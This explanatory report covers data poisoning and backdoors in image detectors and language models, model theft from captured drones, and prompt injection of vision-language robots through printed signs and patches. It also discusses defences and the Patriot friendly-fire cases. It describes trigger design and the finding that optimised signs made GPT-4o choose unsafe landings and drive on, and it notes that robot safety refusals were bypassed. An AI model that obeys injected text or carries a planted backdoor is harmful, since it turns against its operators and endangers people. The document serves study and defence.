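A robot also needs a useful response when the alarm goes off. If it has a working link, it can send the picture to its operator, who will probably recognise a truck with a strange poster on its roof. A drone without a link has to attack anyway or break off. If it breaks off, the enemy can stop the attack just by setting off the alarm, as with the GVR-BOT.

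## Poisoned training data and stolen models, from 2017 to 2026

An adversarial patch misleads a detector whose training data is intact. An enemy can also interfere earlier, by tampering with the pictures or labels the detector learns from. Researchers call this data poisoning. It can give the detector a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in view.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted a backdoor in a detector for American road signs. They copied training pictures of stop signs and pasted an image of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note, on to each sign. They labelled these copies as speed-limit signs and trained the detector on both the original and altered pictures.

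| Trigger in the training data | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the trigger labelled as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | Not given |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office. The detector labelled the stop sign a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence, though this was only one sign in one photograph.

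Training produces a backdoor in the same way as it produces any other skill. The altered pictures add to the error *E* unless the detector labels a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign, and the unaltered pictures add to it if the detector gives that label to a stop sign without the square. Weights that fit both sets of pictures detect the square and let it override everything else. Gu and colleagues found groups of units in one of their networks that responded only when the trigger was present.

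An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger pattern first and trains the model to respond to it, whereas the maker of an adversarial patch has to compute a pattern that fools an existing model. The trigger can therefore be a plain shape, with no fine detail that would blur at a distance.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

Suppose a backdoored detector is right on 90 percent of pictures without the trigger and 10 percent of pictures with it. If a share *s* of the test pictures contain the trigger, the measured accuracy is

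accuracy = (1 − *s*) × 90% + *s* × 10%

The poisoned detector scores 90 percent on a test set with no triggers, the same as an unpoisoned one. If one picture in 1,000 contains the trigger, the score falls to 89.92 percent. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.3 points in a test on 10,000 pictures, so nobody would notice the drop.

Researchers get round this with a second test set. For example, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes stamping a white 3-by-3-pixel square on the test pictures. This works because the researchers planted the trigger and know what it is, whereas a buyer would have to guess. With only eight colours, a 3-by-3 square has 8⁹, or about 134 million, possible patterns, and the trigger could be any size or shape.

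Checking accuracy separately for each kind of object can help a little in detecting the attack. In the version triggered by a picture of a bomb, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 percent, a drop that the average partly hid. But a buyer would need a clean detector for comparison, and could easily attribute the drop to poor training.

Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored network on clean pictures of Swedish road signs, as a customer who had downloaded it might do. It then classified 74.9 percent of the Swedish signs correctly without the trigger and 61.6 percent with it. The trigger lowered a clean network's accuracy only from 72.7 to 70.2 percent. The backdoor was weaker after retraining but still worked on signs the attacker had never seen.

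### Two hundred and fifty documents

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, which suggested that very large datasets were hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

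Researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained a piece of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. A successfully poisoned model produced normal text until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data, which totaled 260 billion tokens. An earlier study had used a share of 0.1 percent, which here would have required about 155,000 documents.

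Adding more clean data did little to weaken the poison's effect. One likely reason is that the trigger phrase never appears in the clean documents, so nothing in them trains the model to respond to it differently.

Anthropic describes these backdoors, which make a model produce gibberish, as simple and low-stakes. Souly and colleagues did not test whether they survive the safety training that a model normally receives afterwards. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

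A backdoor can require several times more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes one that makes a language model secretly operate a software tool. It never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49 percent of the data, and it became common only from about 1,000. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

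### Does this apply to image detectors?

The evidence for detectors is mixed. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports a backdoor triggered by a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack's success levelled off once about 0.9 percent of the training pictures contained the trigger. Adding poisoned pictures to one collection raises both their number and their share, so this test can't show which matters. In a collection of 5 million pictures, 0.9 percent would be 45,000, but if only the number matters, a few hundred might be enough, and one dishonest employee could add that many.

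Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, found that poisoned data alone does not reliably plant a backdoor in a detector, because a detector can put two labels on the same object. In one set of tests, an older method made detectors give the attacker's label to more than 99 percent of triggered objects. But the detectors also reported the true label for 45 to 76 percent of those objects, so a drone looking for tanks might still detect a tank that carries the trigger.

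Dunnett and colleagues then gave the attacker control of the training program as well as the data. They added a penalty *P* to the error:

total error = *E* + *λ* × *P*

*λ* is the weight of the penalty. If the detector has confidence *p* in the true label of an object with the trigger, the penalty is roughly −ln(1 − *p*). It rises from 0.7 at 50 percent confidence to 4.6 at 99 percent, so training pushes down the detector's confidence in the true label. The table shows how often a blue square made four detectors miss a road sign. The poisoned-data columns give results for one of several older methods.

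| Detector | Poisoned data only, digital square | Poisoned data only, real square | Control of training, digital square | Control of training, real square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59% | 15% | 94% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4% | 1% | 95% | 62% |
| DINO | 94% | 70% | 98% | 85% |
| YOLOv5 | 65% | 36% | 93% | 66% |

The 250-document result therefore doesn't carry over directly. An attacker who only adds poisoned pictures to the training data may achieve little, depending on the detector, but one who controls the training computer can hide most of the signs. Retraining on 50 or 100 clean pictures worked poorly, and in most cases the trigger still hid more than 40 percent of the signs.

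All this concerns road signs, and the attack is harder against a drone's camera. *DETOUR* (2026) lists changes in light, printing and viewing angle among the things that weaken a physical trigger. The trigger's size in the image also matters. Dunnett and colleagues made the trigger a tenth as wide as the object and discarded any that covered fewer than 4 pixels. In the earlier example of a camera 120 metres away, a 4-metre vehicle covers 33 pixels, so a trigger a tenth as wide would cover about 3. An attacker could use a larger trigger, such as a coloured tarpaulin.

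### Who handles the data

A military detector often starts as a model that somebody else trained on public pictures. Engineers then retrain it on military ones, which contractors or soldiers have labelled. Each step gives someone a chance to tamper:

| Source | Who could tamper with it |
|---|---|
| Public image collections | Anyone who can post or edit the pictures |
| Pretrained models | Whoever trained the model, or an intruder who replaces the file |
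| Labelling contractors | A dishonest employee or an intruder |
| Battlefield video | The enemy, by changing what the camera records |
| Shared training platforms | Platform staff, an intruder, or a company that supplies a finished model |

Ukraine has one of the most valuable collections of military training data. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models on the Avengers* describes the Avengers Labs platform, which holds 5 million labelled frames, most of them from the DELTA combat system. A detection system trained on these frames processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, according to the ministry, finds 70 percent of enemy targets.

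More organisations are gaining access to such data. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes a separate "Dataroom" in which Ukrainian companies can train and check their models. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the contractor Enabled Intelligence will train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Ukraine agreed to share battlefield data with Germany in April 2026 and with Britain in August.

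Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine removes identifying details from the Avengers Labs data, releases it after a delay and does not let British companies download the collection. The ministry also rejects companies whose owners or managers have ties to Russia. Most of these rules protect secret information. Only the background checks do much to prevent poisoning, and a company that can't download the data can still deliver a backdoored model.

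Reviewers who check labels by hand can see poisoned frames without recognizing them as an attack. Suppose someone has slipped 250 poisoned frames into the 5 million, and reviewers check a random 1 percent, or 50,000 frames. They have about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰) of seeing at least one poisoned frame. But if 1 percent of all labels are wrong by mistake, the reviewers will also find about 500 ordinary errors, and two or three poisoned frames will look no different.

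An enemy may be able to poison training data without access to the dataset. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks*, imagine an army that paints red stars on its armoured vehicles while its opponent is collecting training images. The opponent's detector learns to identify the vehicles by the star. When war begins, the army removes the stars to hide its vehicles, or paints stars on civilian vehicles so that the opponent attacks those.

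Every label in that collection would be correct, so reviewers would find nothing to fix. But the trick works only if nearly every vehicle carries the star, because training also corrects the detector whenever it misses a tank without one. It also suits peacetime better than a long war, because a platform that keeps receiving new combat footage, as Avengers Labs does, would soon have images of tanks without stars. The first units to meet those tanks would still have an outdated detector.

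### The Marine Corps comparison

In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, US Marine Corps student Strom (2021) used simulated data to test whether it is easier to poison a model or to deceive a finished one. The data were points on a plane in two groups, which a simple classifier separated with a straight line. The attacker knew everything about the classifier and wanted it to put one chosen point in the wrong group.

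An adversarial example makes a classifier mislabel a chosen point by moving that point across the line between classes. Strom's poisoning attack instead moved a single training point until the line shifted past the chosen point. Over 10,000 trials, the poisoning attack needed a change 164.9 times larger on average than the adversarial example did.

The ratio is so high because each point has little effect on its group's average. If a group has 100 points, for example, moving one by a distance *d* moves the average by only *d*/100. The line lies about midway between the two groups' averages, so it moves by roughly *d*/200.

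The poisoned classifiers also kept only 77.5 percent of their original accuracy, so an ordinary test would have exposed the attack. The BadNets detectors lost at most 3 points, because their poison took effect only when the trigger was present. Strom tried a second type of classifier, but the attack often failed and the comparison was inconclusive.

The thesis fairly compares two attacks that each change one point, but it offers little insight into backdoors. The size of a change matters only if the attacker has to hide it. An attacker with access to the training files can add hundreds of pictures instead of moving one point a long way. Strom notes that military deception usually relies on large, obvious changes, such as covering a tank in foliage.

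### What a captured drone gives away

Stealing a model is much easier than poisoning one, because armies send drones carrying their models toward the enemy every day, and the enemy can recover any that come down intact. If one drone in 100 came down intact (a rate invented for illustration), the chance of at least one doing so in 300 flights would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

Ukrainian specialists have examined several AI-equipped Russian drones. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes an FPV drone with automatic final guidance that Ukrainian jamming brought down in the Kherson region before it could lock on to a target. The commander of the Birds of Magyar unit analysed it on video. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence published the components of the V2U, a drone that searches for and selects targets by itself. Hubina (2025)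 reports in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* that the V2U's Chinese-made minicomputer contains an Nvidia Jetson Orin.

According to TechRadar, a Ukrainian ministry adviser said that only the V2U had previously used the same set-up as the Molniya, the type of drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. If the two drones also share a model, an intact wreck of either could expose the model used in both. Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, counts nine Nvidia parts from seven types of drone and missile in Ukraine's public database of components from Russian weapons.

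These examinations mostly identify hardware. In the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia, the recognition code was also readable. None of these accounts describes anyone copying a model's weights and using them to design an attack, though an army that had done so would have good reason to keep it secret.

An attacker who copies a model gains white-box rather than black-box access to it, although RAND's small-image experiment suggests that this adds little if the attacker can already build a good substitute. The bigger gain may be unlimited practice, because the attacker can test a pattern thousands of times in a workshop without risking a vehicle. Starck and colleagues add that an enemy could use a model's answers to work out which pictures it was trained on. If those included pictures of the enemy's own secret weapon, the enemy would learn that the weapon had been discovered.

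### Encryption, erasure and rotation

Encrypting the weights makes them useless to anyone without the key. But the drone needs the key to decrypt and use them, and without a radio link it has to carry the key on board. If the key is stored permanently, an enemy who captures the drone gets both the key and the model. If the crew instead load the key before launch into memory that is erased when the power goes off, the enemy can't recover the model from a drone that has lost power, but even a brief power failure in flight leaves the drone without its detector.

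Encryption also fails to protect the model if the enemy can run the captured drone. Starck and colleagues point out that someone who can show a model pictures and observe its responses can reconstruct much of what it has learned without breaking the encryption. A screen in front of the camera could show 30 pictures a second, or about 2.6 million a day. Starck and colleagues recommend keeping strict track of such equipment, but this is hardly possible with a drone designed to crash behind enemy lines.

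Erasure means the drone deletes its key or weights when it detects a crash or someone opening the case. A crash may cut the power before the drone can delete them, and an overly sensitive sensor will wipe the model after a near miss. Rotation means replacing the model regularly, so a stolen one soon goes out of date.

These two defences work better together. Suppose a unit flies 50 drones a day, one in 100 comes down intact, and erasure works nine times in ten.

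| Defence | Average flights before the enemy gets a readable model | Days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2 |
| Erasure | 1,000 | 20 |

Replacing the model every two days would be infeasible, since RAND estimates that a fix takes days to weeks to develop. Replacing it every two weeks is at least conceivable, and with erasure the enemy would often have no copy by then. But the new model will have learned from much the same pictures, so an attack designed for the old one may work on both. Replacing the model also doesn't remove a backdoor if the poison is in the data both models share. A sensible army would test its drones as if the enemy already had the model.

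### No known case in a fielded weapon

No one is publicly known to have poisoned the model in a fielded weapon. The examples in this field come from laboratories, and most involve road signs or language models.

That is less reassuring than it sounds. Military Aerospace's *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) reports that DARPA officials warned there was no way to assess deployed military AI for such weaknesses. A successful backdoor would also leave little evidence. If it made a one-way drone fly past tanks with a certain mark on the roof, the drone's makers would see only a miss, which would not stand out in a system that finds only 70 percent of its targets anyway.

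Still, poisoning is probably rare, for practical reasons. The attacker must act months ahead, guess which data the army will use, and hope that the trigger still works through a cheap camera in bad light. A jammer or a net works the same day, and its user can see whether it worked.

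## Robots that obey language, from 2023 to 2026

A detector only labels what a camera records, so programmers still have to write the rules for what the robot does next. Since about 2023, engineers have used language models for part of that job, which can turn an order in ordinary words into a series of steps.

In the simpler arrangement, the language model only plans. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on robots, explains that the model often writes its plan in a fixed format such as JSON, which lists values under named headings. An order to take water to a forward position might become a destination, a speed and an instruction to return. Ordinary control software then carries out whatever the list contains.

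A vision-language-action model, or VLA, produces the movements as well. Google DeepMind's RT-2, published in July 2023, was an early example. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists some of its successors, including OpenVLA, which anyone can download, and π0. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, write such a model as

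*a*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *l*)

Here *x*ₜ is the camera image at time *t*, *l* is the instruction and *a*ₜ is the movement. The software cuts the image into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers. It also turns the words of the instruction into lists of numbers, and a single network processes all the lists together.

RT-2 chooses movements much as a language model chooses words. It divides the range of each movement into 256 steps and picks one step for each. For a vehicle that can drive at speeds from −2 to 2 metres per second, a step would be 4/256 ≈ 0.016 metres per second, which is fine enough for smooth driving. The robot moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. Training works as it does for a detector, except that the correct answers are movements recorded while people steered robots.

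### Who has used it

No public report describes a VLA controlling a robot in combat. The language-control system closest to military use is Anura, voice-command software from the American company Primordial Labs. According to Janes, US Army special forces use it to command small drones, and the company planned tests with units of two Army divisions. But Military Times (2025) quotes the company's chief executive as saying the software used no large language models. Voice control therefore doesn't necessarily expose a robot to the attacks described below.

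The US Army has also arranged tests of a VLA. *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025) reports agreements totaling about $15.5 million with three companies, which were to fit their software to existing Army vehicles for soldiers to evaluate in May 2026. One of them, Scout AI, describes its Fury software as a VLA that relies on cameras alone. Scout AI (2025) called its share "a major contract" and said the Army might later buy up to $150 million worth of units. No results from the evaluation appear to be public.

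In February 2026 Scout AI showed a film of Fury directing a ground vehicle and several drones from a commander's general order. The company says the demonstration took place on real terrain in California with no script and nobody at the controls (Scout AI, 2026). Because the company made the film itself, viewers can't tell how many attempts the demonstration took.

Most of the rest is still at the stage of contests and announcements:

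- **United States, drone groups.** In January 2026 the Pentagon offered companies up to $100 million for software that lets troops direct mixed groups of drones, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the results were still unpublished on 19 November.
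- **United States, combat vehicles.** In October 2026 General Dynamics Land Systems and Primordial Labs agreed to explore language control, as Singsit (2026), in *GDLS and Primordial Labs partner on natural language vehicle control*, reports. Szondy (2026), in *If I could talk to the Main Battle Tank*, names the Abrams tank as a candidate.
- **Russia.** A Russian developer presented software that lets an operator command a group of air and ground drones by voice or text, according to Life.ru's *Сказал — передал команду* (2026). The article's illustration is an image that its editors generated with ChatGPT, so it is no evidence that the software works.

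OpenAI is working with two of the companies in the Pentagon's contest. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI's model would only translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not fly the drones, control weapons or choose targets. This limited role gives some protection, because a model that receives only the commander's voice has no camera through which an enemy could show it a message.

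### Orders and observations in one stream

A model with a camera is more exposed because the meaning of any writing in the image can influence its output much as the order does. The order and the image enter the network separately, but the software turns both into the same kind of numbers and mixes them, with no reliable record of who wrote what.

Robots that obey language can be attacked through prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a language model's input and the model wrongly treats it as an instruction. Engineers can fix a similar fault in ROS 1 by adding authentication, but a robot cannot authenticate the text on an ordinary road sign because the sign carries no code to check.

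A robot should stop at a stop sign and keep out of a field with a minefield warning, so programming it to ignore all writing would be a poor solution. Whether to trust a sign depends on who put it up and why, and the image may not show either.

### Signs that redirect drones and vehicles

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested how far readable signs could change a robot's decisions. It used two models that interpret images and text: OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a smaller model that anyone can download. In one task, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing. In another, a car had to decide whether to brake, turn or drive on. In the third, a drone had to find a particular police car.

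The attacker could query the model and knew its task and standing instructions, but had no access to its weights. A program searched for the sign wording and appearance that worked best across many pictures. The researchers then tested the signs on pictures the program had not used. They also tested printed signs on a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle parked in front of it. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

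| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, pictures | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving, pictures | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding a police car, pictures | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Real vehicle, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The columns without a sign matter because InternVL often made the unsafe choice even when no sign was present. In the driving pictures, the sign raised InternVL's error rate by only 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o.

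Burbano and colleagues also tested the landing task in a simulator. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the debris-strewn roof in 92 percent of flights when there was one. This figure is not directly comparable to the 71 percent for still pictures, because the simulator used a single pair of roofs.

Unlike many adversarial patches, the signs worked about as well on paper as on a screen, because a sign only has to be legible. Suppose a model needs letters 10 pixels high and the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels. Letters 30 cm high would then be readable from 30 metres, and a drone at 120 metres would need letters 1.2 metres high. Letters that size would fit on a roof but would be hard to hide from people.

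The test on the real vehicle used a small indoor research machine, and its success rates count the model's answers to photographs from the vehicle's camera, not collisions. Nobody in the study tested a sign on a real drone in flight. Researchers have, however, bypassed the safety refusals of commercial robots that run on language models.

### Patterns and objects that disrupt robot arms

Attackers can also disrupt a VLA without words. Nearly all the physical tests so far involve robot arms working at a table, so they are better evidence about the models than about military vehicles.

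Wang and colleagues computed a patch from only the first 40 camera frames of a task and left it in view for the rest. In simulation, the robot then failed in 72 to 90 percent of attempts, depending on the kind of task. When the patch was based on only ten frames, it failed in 33 to 83 percent. They report that such patches also reduced success significantly on real robots. Computing the patches required information from inside the model.

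Attackers can also use a patch to pause a robot. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a printed patch stopped a robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm carried on when the researchers removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back.

Recovery isn't always so easy. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) describes simulations in which the harm persisted after the patch was removed, because the robot's wrong movements had already changed the scene. An arm that has only stopped can resume its task, but it may not be able to finish if it has knocked its target off the table. Similarly, a supply robot that has driven into a ditch stays there after the misleading picture is out of view.

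Attacks can also use three-dimensional objects. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested one with a computed design, which cut task success by 14 to 19 percent even when only one of the robot's cameras recorded it. The object had more effect through the wrist cameras than through the top camera, probably because the wrist cameras supply more of the information the task requires.

*RedVLA* (2026) used ordinary objects instead of a computed pattern. Real robot arms normally completed simple jobs, such as putting a carrot on a bowl, more than 90 percent of the time. When a knife lay on the target object or cups stood in the way, the arms behaved unsafely in more than 80 percent of trials, sometimes picking up the knife. This rate is approximate because there were only ten trials per task. An enemy would find this kind of attack much easier to copy than a computed patch.

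Computed patches may also work on models that the attacker has never studied. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, designed a patch using one robot model and tried it on others in simulation:

| Model | Success, no patch | Success, random pattern | Success, computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, used to design the patch | 96% | 62% | 35% |
| LaWAM, not used | 99% | 92% | 42% |

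On FastWAM, more than half of the damage came from just having a strange pattern in view. On LaWAM, the random pattern did little, so the fall to 42 percent is better evidence that the computed design itself transfers.

### Does broader understanding help?

Supporters of language models in robots argue that a model with broad knowledge should be harder to fool than a narrow detector. A model trained on text that covers practical jokes and cardboard boxes might at least have flagged the Marines' moving box as suspicious. It can also use information from the whole scene, which matters most in situations that nobody thought to include in the training pictures.

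Some of the evidence supports this. Simple signs often failed in Burbano and colleagues' tests. In one example, someone held up a sign urging a car to go on, but GPT-4o chose to stop because pedestrians were crossing. In the landing task, well-chosen words in plain black and white worked on GPT-4o only about a quarter of the time. Badly chosen words worked 6 percent of the time, even after the program had improved the sign's colours.

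Once the program had improved both the wording and the appearance of the signs, however, they worked more often on GPT-4o than on InternVL in every test in the table. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes without a sign, so the more accurate model was also easier to redirect. Burbano and colleagues attribute the signs' greater success on GPT-4o to its better reading of text. A detector that can't read would not respond to the words. GPT-4o also responded to signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which gave the attacker more languages to choose from.

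Identifying the danger did not always prevent the wrong decision. In the test with the real vehicle, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that driving on was safe.

Two models from 2024 are too few to support a general conclusion. They differ in much more than how well they read, and newer models may be better at judging whether a sign makes sense. False signs also fool people. In December 1944, German commandos in American uniforms switched road signs in the Ardennes to misdirect American troops. A fair test would compare a current model, a narrow detector and a human driver on the same route. Until someone runs that test, it seems safest to assume that broad understanding reduces accidental errors but gives an enemy another way to cause errors deliberately.

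### Channels, signatures and checkers

Engineers can limit the damage even if the model remains easy to mislead. One defence is to keep commands and observations in separate channels, so that only the command channel can change the mission. In a strict version, the camera software passes on only fixed categories such as "road", "person" and "obstacle", with distances. The planning model then never receives the words on a sign, so it also misses real minefield warnings unless someone has added a category for them.

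A looser version is to label text from the camera as untrusted and train the model not to follow it. This keeps the useful information, but the training may fail on signs unlike those in its training data. Burbano and colleagues suggest filters that look for writing in the image or for injected instructions in the model's output, but these can also miss unfamiliar attacks.

Signed orders use the authentication described earlier for ROS 2, which stops an enemy from forging orders over the radio or replaying old ones. Words written on a physical sign can still change the robot's mission unless the robot requires a valid signature for every such change. A signature also doesn't ensure that the model carries out a genuine order sensibly.

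The last defence is an independent checker, a small conventional program between the model and the motors or weapons. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) describes a robot with layered behaviours. The top layer stops the robot if it overheats, the next sends it to recharge, and the user's task comes last. A higher layer always overrides a lower one, and users can't edit the safety layers.

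On a military robot, the checker could enforce a top speed, a permitted area and a lock on the weapon that opens only for a signed order. It applies these limits whatever caused the model's error, so it works against signs, patches and ordinary mistakes. Because the checker is short and has exact rules, engineers can prove that its code follows them. But it needs trustworthy data, and if it shares a satellite receiver with the model, one false position can cause errors in both.

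| Defence | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Separate channels | A sign acts as a new order | A sign gives false information about the road |
| Signed orders | An enemy forges or replays a radio order | The model carries out a real order badly |
| Independent checker | The robot breaks a written rule, whatever the cause | The robot does something harmful that no rule forbids |

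Defences for the model itself are also improving. *CertVLA* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee against patches and textured objects that cover only a limited part of the image. The researchers tested it on a real robot arm, but in only ten trials.

### A supply robot and a false detour

Suppose a supply robot has to drive 6 km to a forward position, which takes 45 minutes at 8 km/h. Its checker has three rules: the robot must stay within 1 km of the planned route, keep out of mapped minefields and arrive within 60 minutes.

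An enemy puts up a false detour sign at a junction, and the robot's camera records it. The language model follows the sign and plans a new 7.5 km route along a farm track, where an attack drone lies in the grass. The new route takes 56 minutes, is never more than 600 metres from the old one and crosses no mapped minefield. The route breaks no rule, so the checker allows it and the robot drives into the ambush.

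If the detour had made the journey 9 km long, it would have taken 67.5 minutes and exceeded the time limit. A checker that calculates the arrival time for every new route would reject this one at the junction, whereas one that tracks only elapsed time would raise the alarm after an hour, when the robot might already be lost. Colledanchise gives a civilian version of this attack, in which thieves keep moving cardboard boxes into a delivery robot's path until it turns into an alley where they can rob it. He suggests detecting the attack with a time limit.

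The army could write a stricter rule that keeps the robot within 200 metres of its planned route. This would catch the 7.5 km detour, but it would also stop robots avoiding a real crater. If, to use invented figures, 200 of every 1,000 trips needed a detour of more than 200 metres and false signs sent robots that far off route on another five, the checker would stop 205 trips, and only about 2 percent of the stops would be due to an enemy.

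Someone then has to decide what each stopped robot should do. If the enemy is also jamming the radio link, the robot can only wait or turn back, and the enemy has stopped the delivery without an ambush. If the link works, an operator who sees the picture may notice that the sign is new or oddly placed. But if the robot sends only the language model's summary, saying that the road is closed and a sign marks the way round, the operator will probably approve the detour.

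## False reports to commanders and other robots

A robot's reports are a target in themselves, because a false position, detection or summary can misdirect people and machines that are working properly. For example, a false report can lead an operator to approve a detour that is sensible given the report, without the enemy touching the operator, the radio or the robot.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

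The best-documented case occurred in the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, when an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The case involved no enemy deception. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes how several small failures produced one false report.

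The Patriot's computer classified objects partly by how they flew. Its description of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was based on many models from around the world, so it was very broad. The Tornado matched that description as it began to descend. The battery then sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without warning the crew. A second, unencrypted IFF mode might have helped, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it could contact its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

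The crew's display showed the symbol for a missile, apparently heading straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

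Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). On 2 April a false ballistic missile appeared on the screens. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes such "ghost tracks" to Patriot radars that stood close together and followed the same aircraft. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, his order removed the human check and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the jet's pilot.

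Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and attacked it. Nobody was hurt.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to one per 20,500 sorties, but they make up 18 percent of the 11 Patriot engagements that Hawley counts. As in the earlier example of military and civilian vehicles, even a tiny error rate matters when real targets are rare.

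Distrusting the system would have been risky too. The Patriots stopped eight of the nine missiles, and probably the ninth. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask for permission. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done.

### Automation bias

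Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies, even when other evidence contradicts it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, warned about it in an unpublished paper in 1992. A general later described the Patriot crews' job to his organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at monitoring a machine that is almost always right and overruling it within seconds when it is wrong.

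An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the "ready" order. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but *Machine Failing* questions whether even experienced operators could have prevented many such accidents, since they had so little time and information. Both arguments have force, because more control helps an operator who has information from a second source, but the crew that fired on the Tornado had almost none.

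*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of trust in two experiments framed as drone warfare. Participants saw eight pictures in a row for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark. Participants said which mark it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times. The robot said that it could be wrong, but not that its advice was random.

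| | In person, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online group did worse than a coin toss. This is possible because reversing an answer that is usually right makes it usually wrong. The robot's agreement also raised people's confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although that agreement carried no information.

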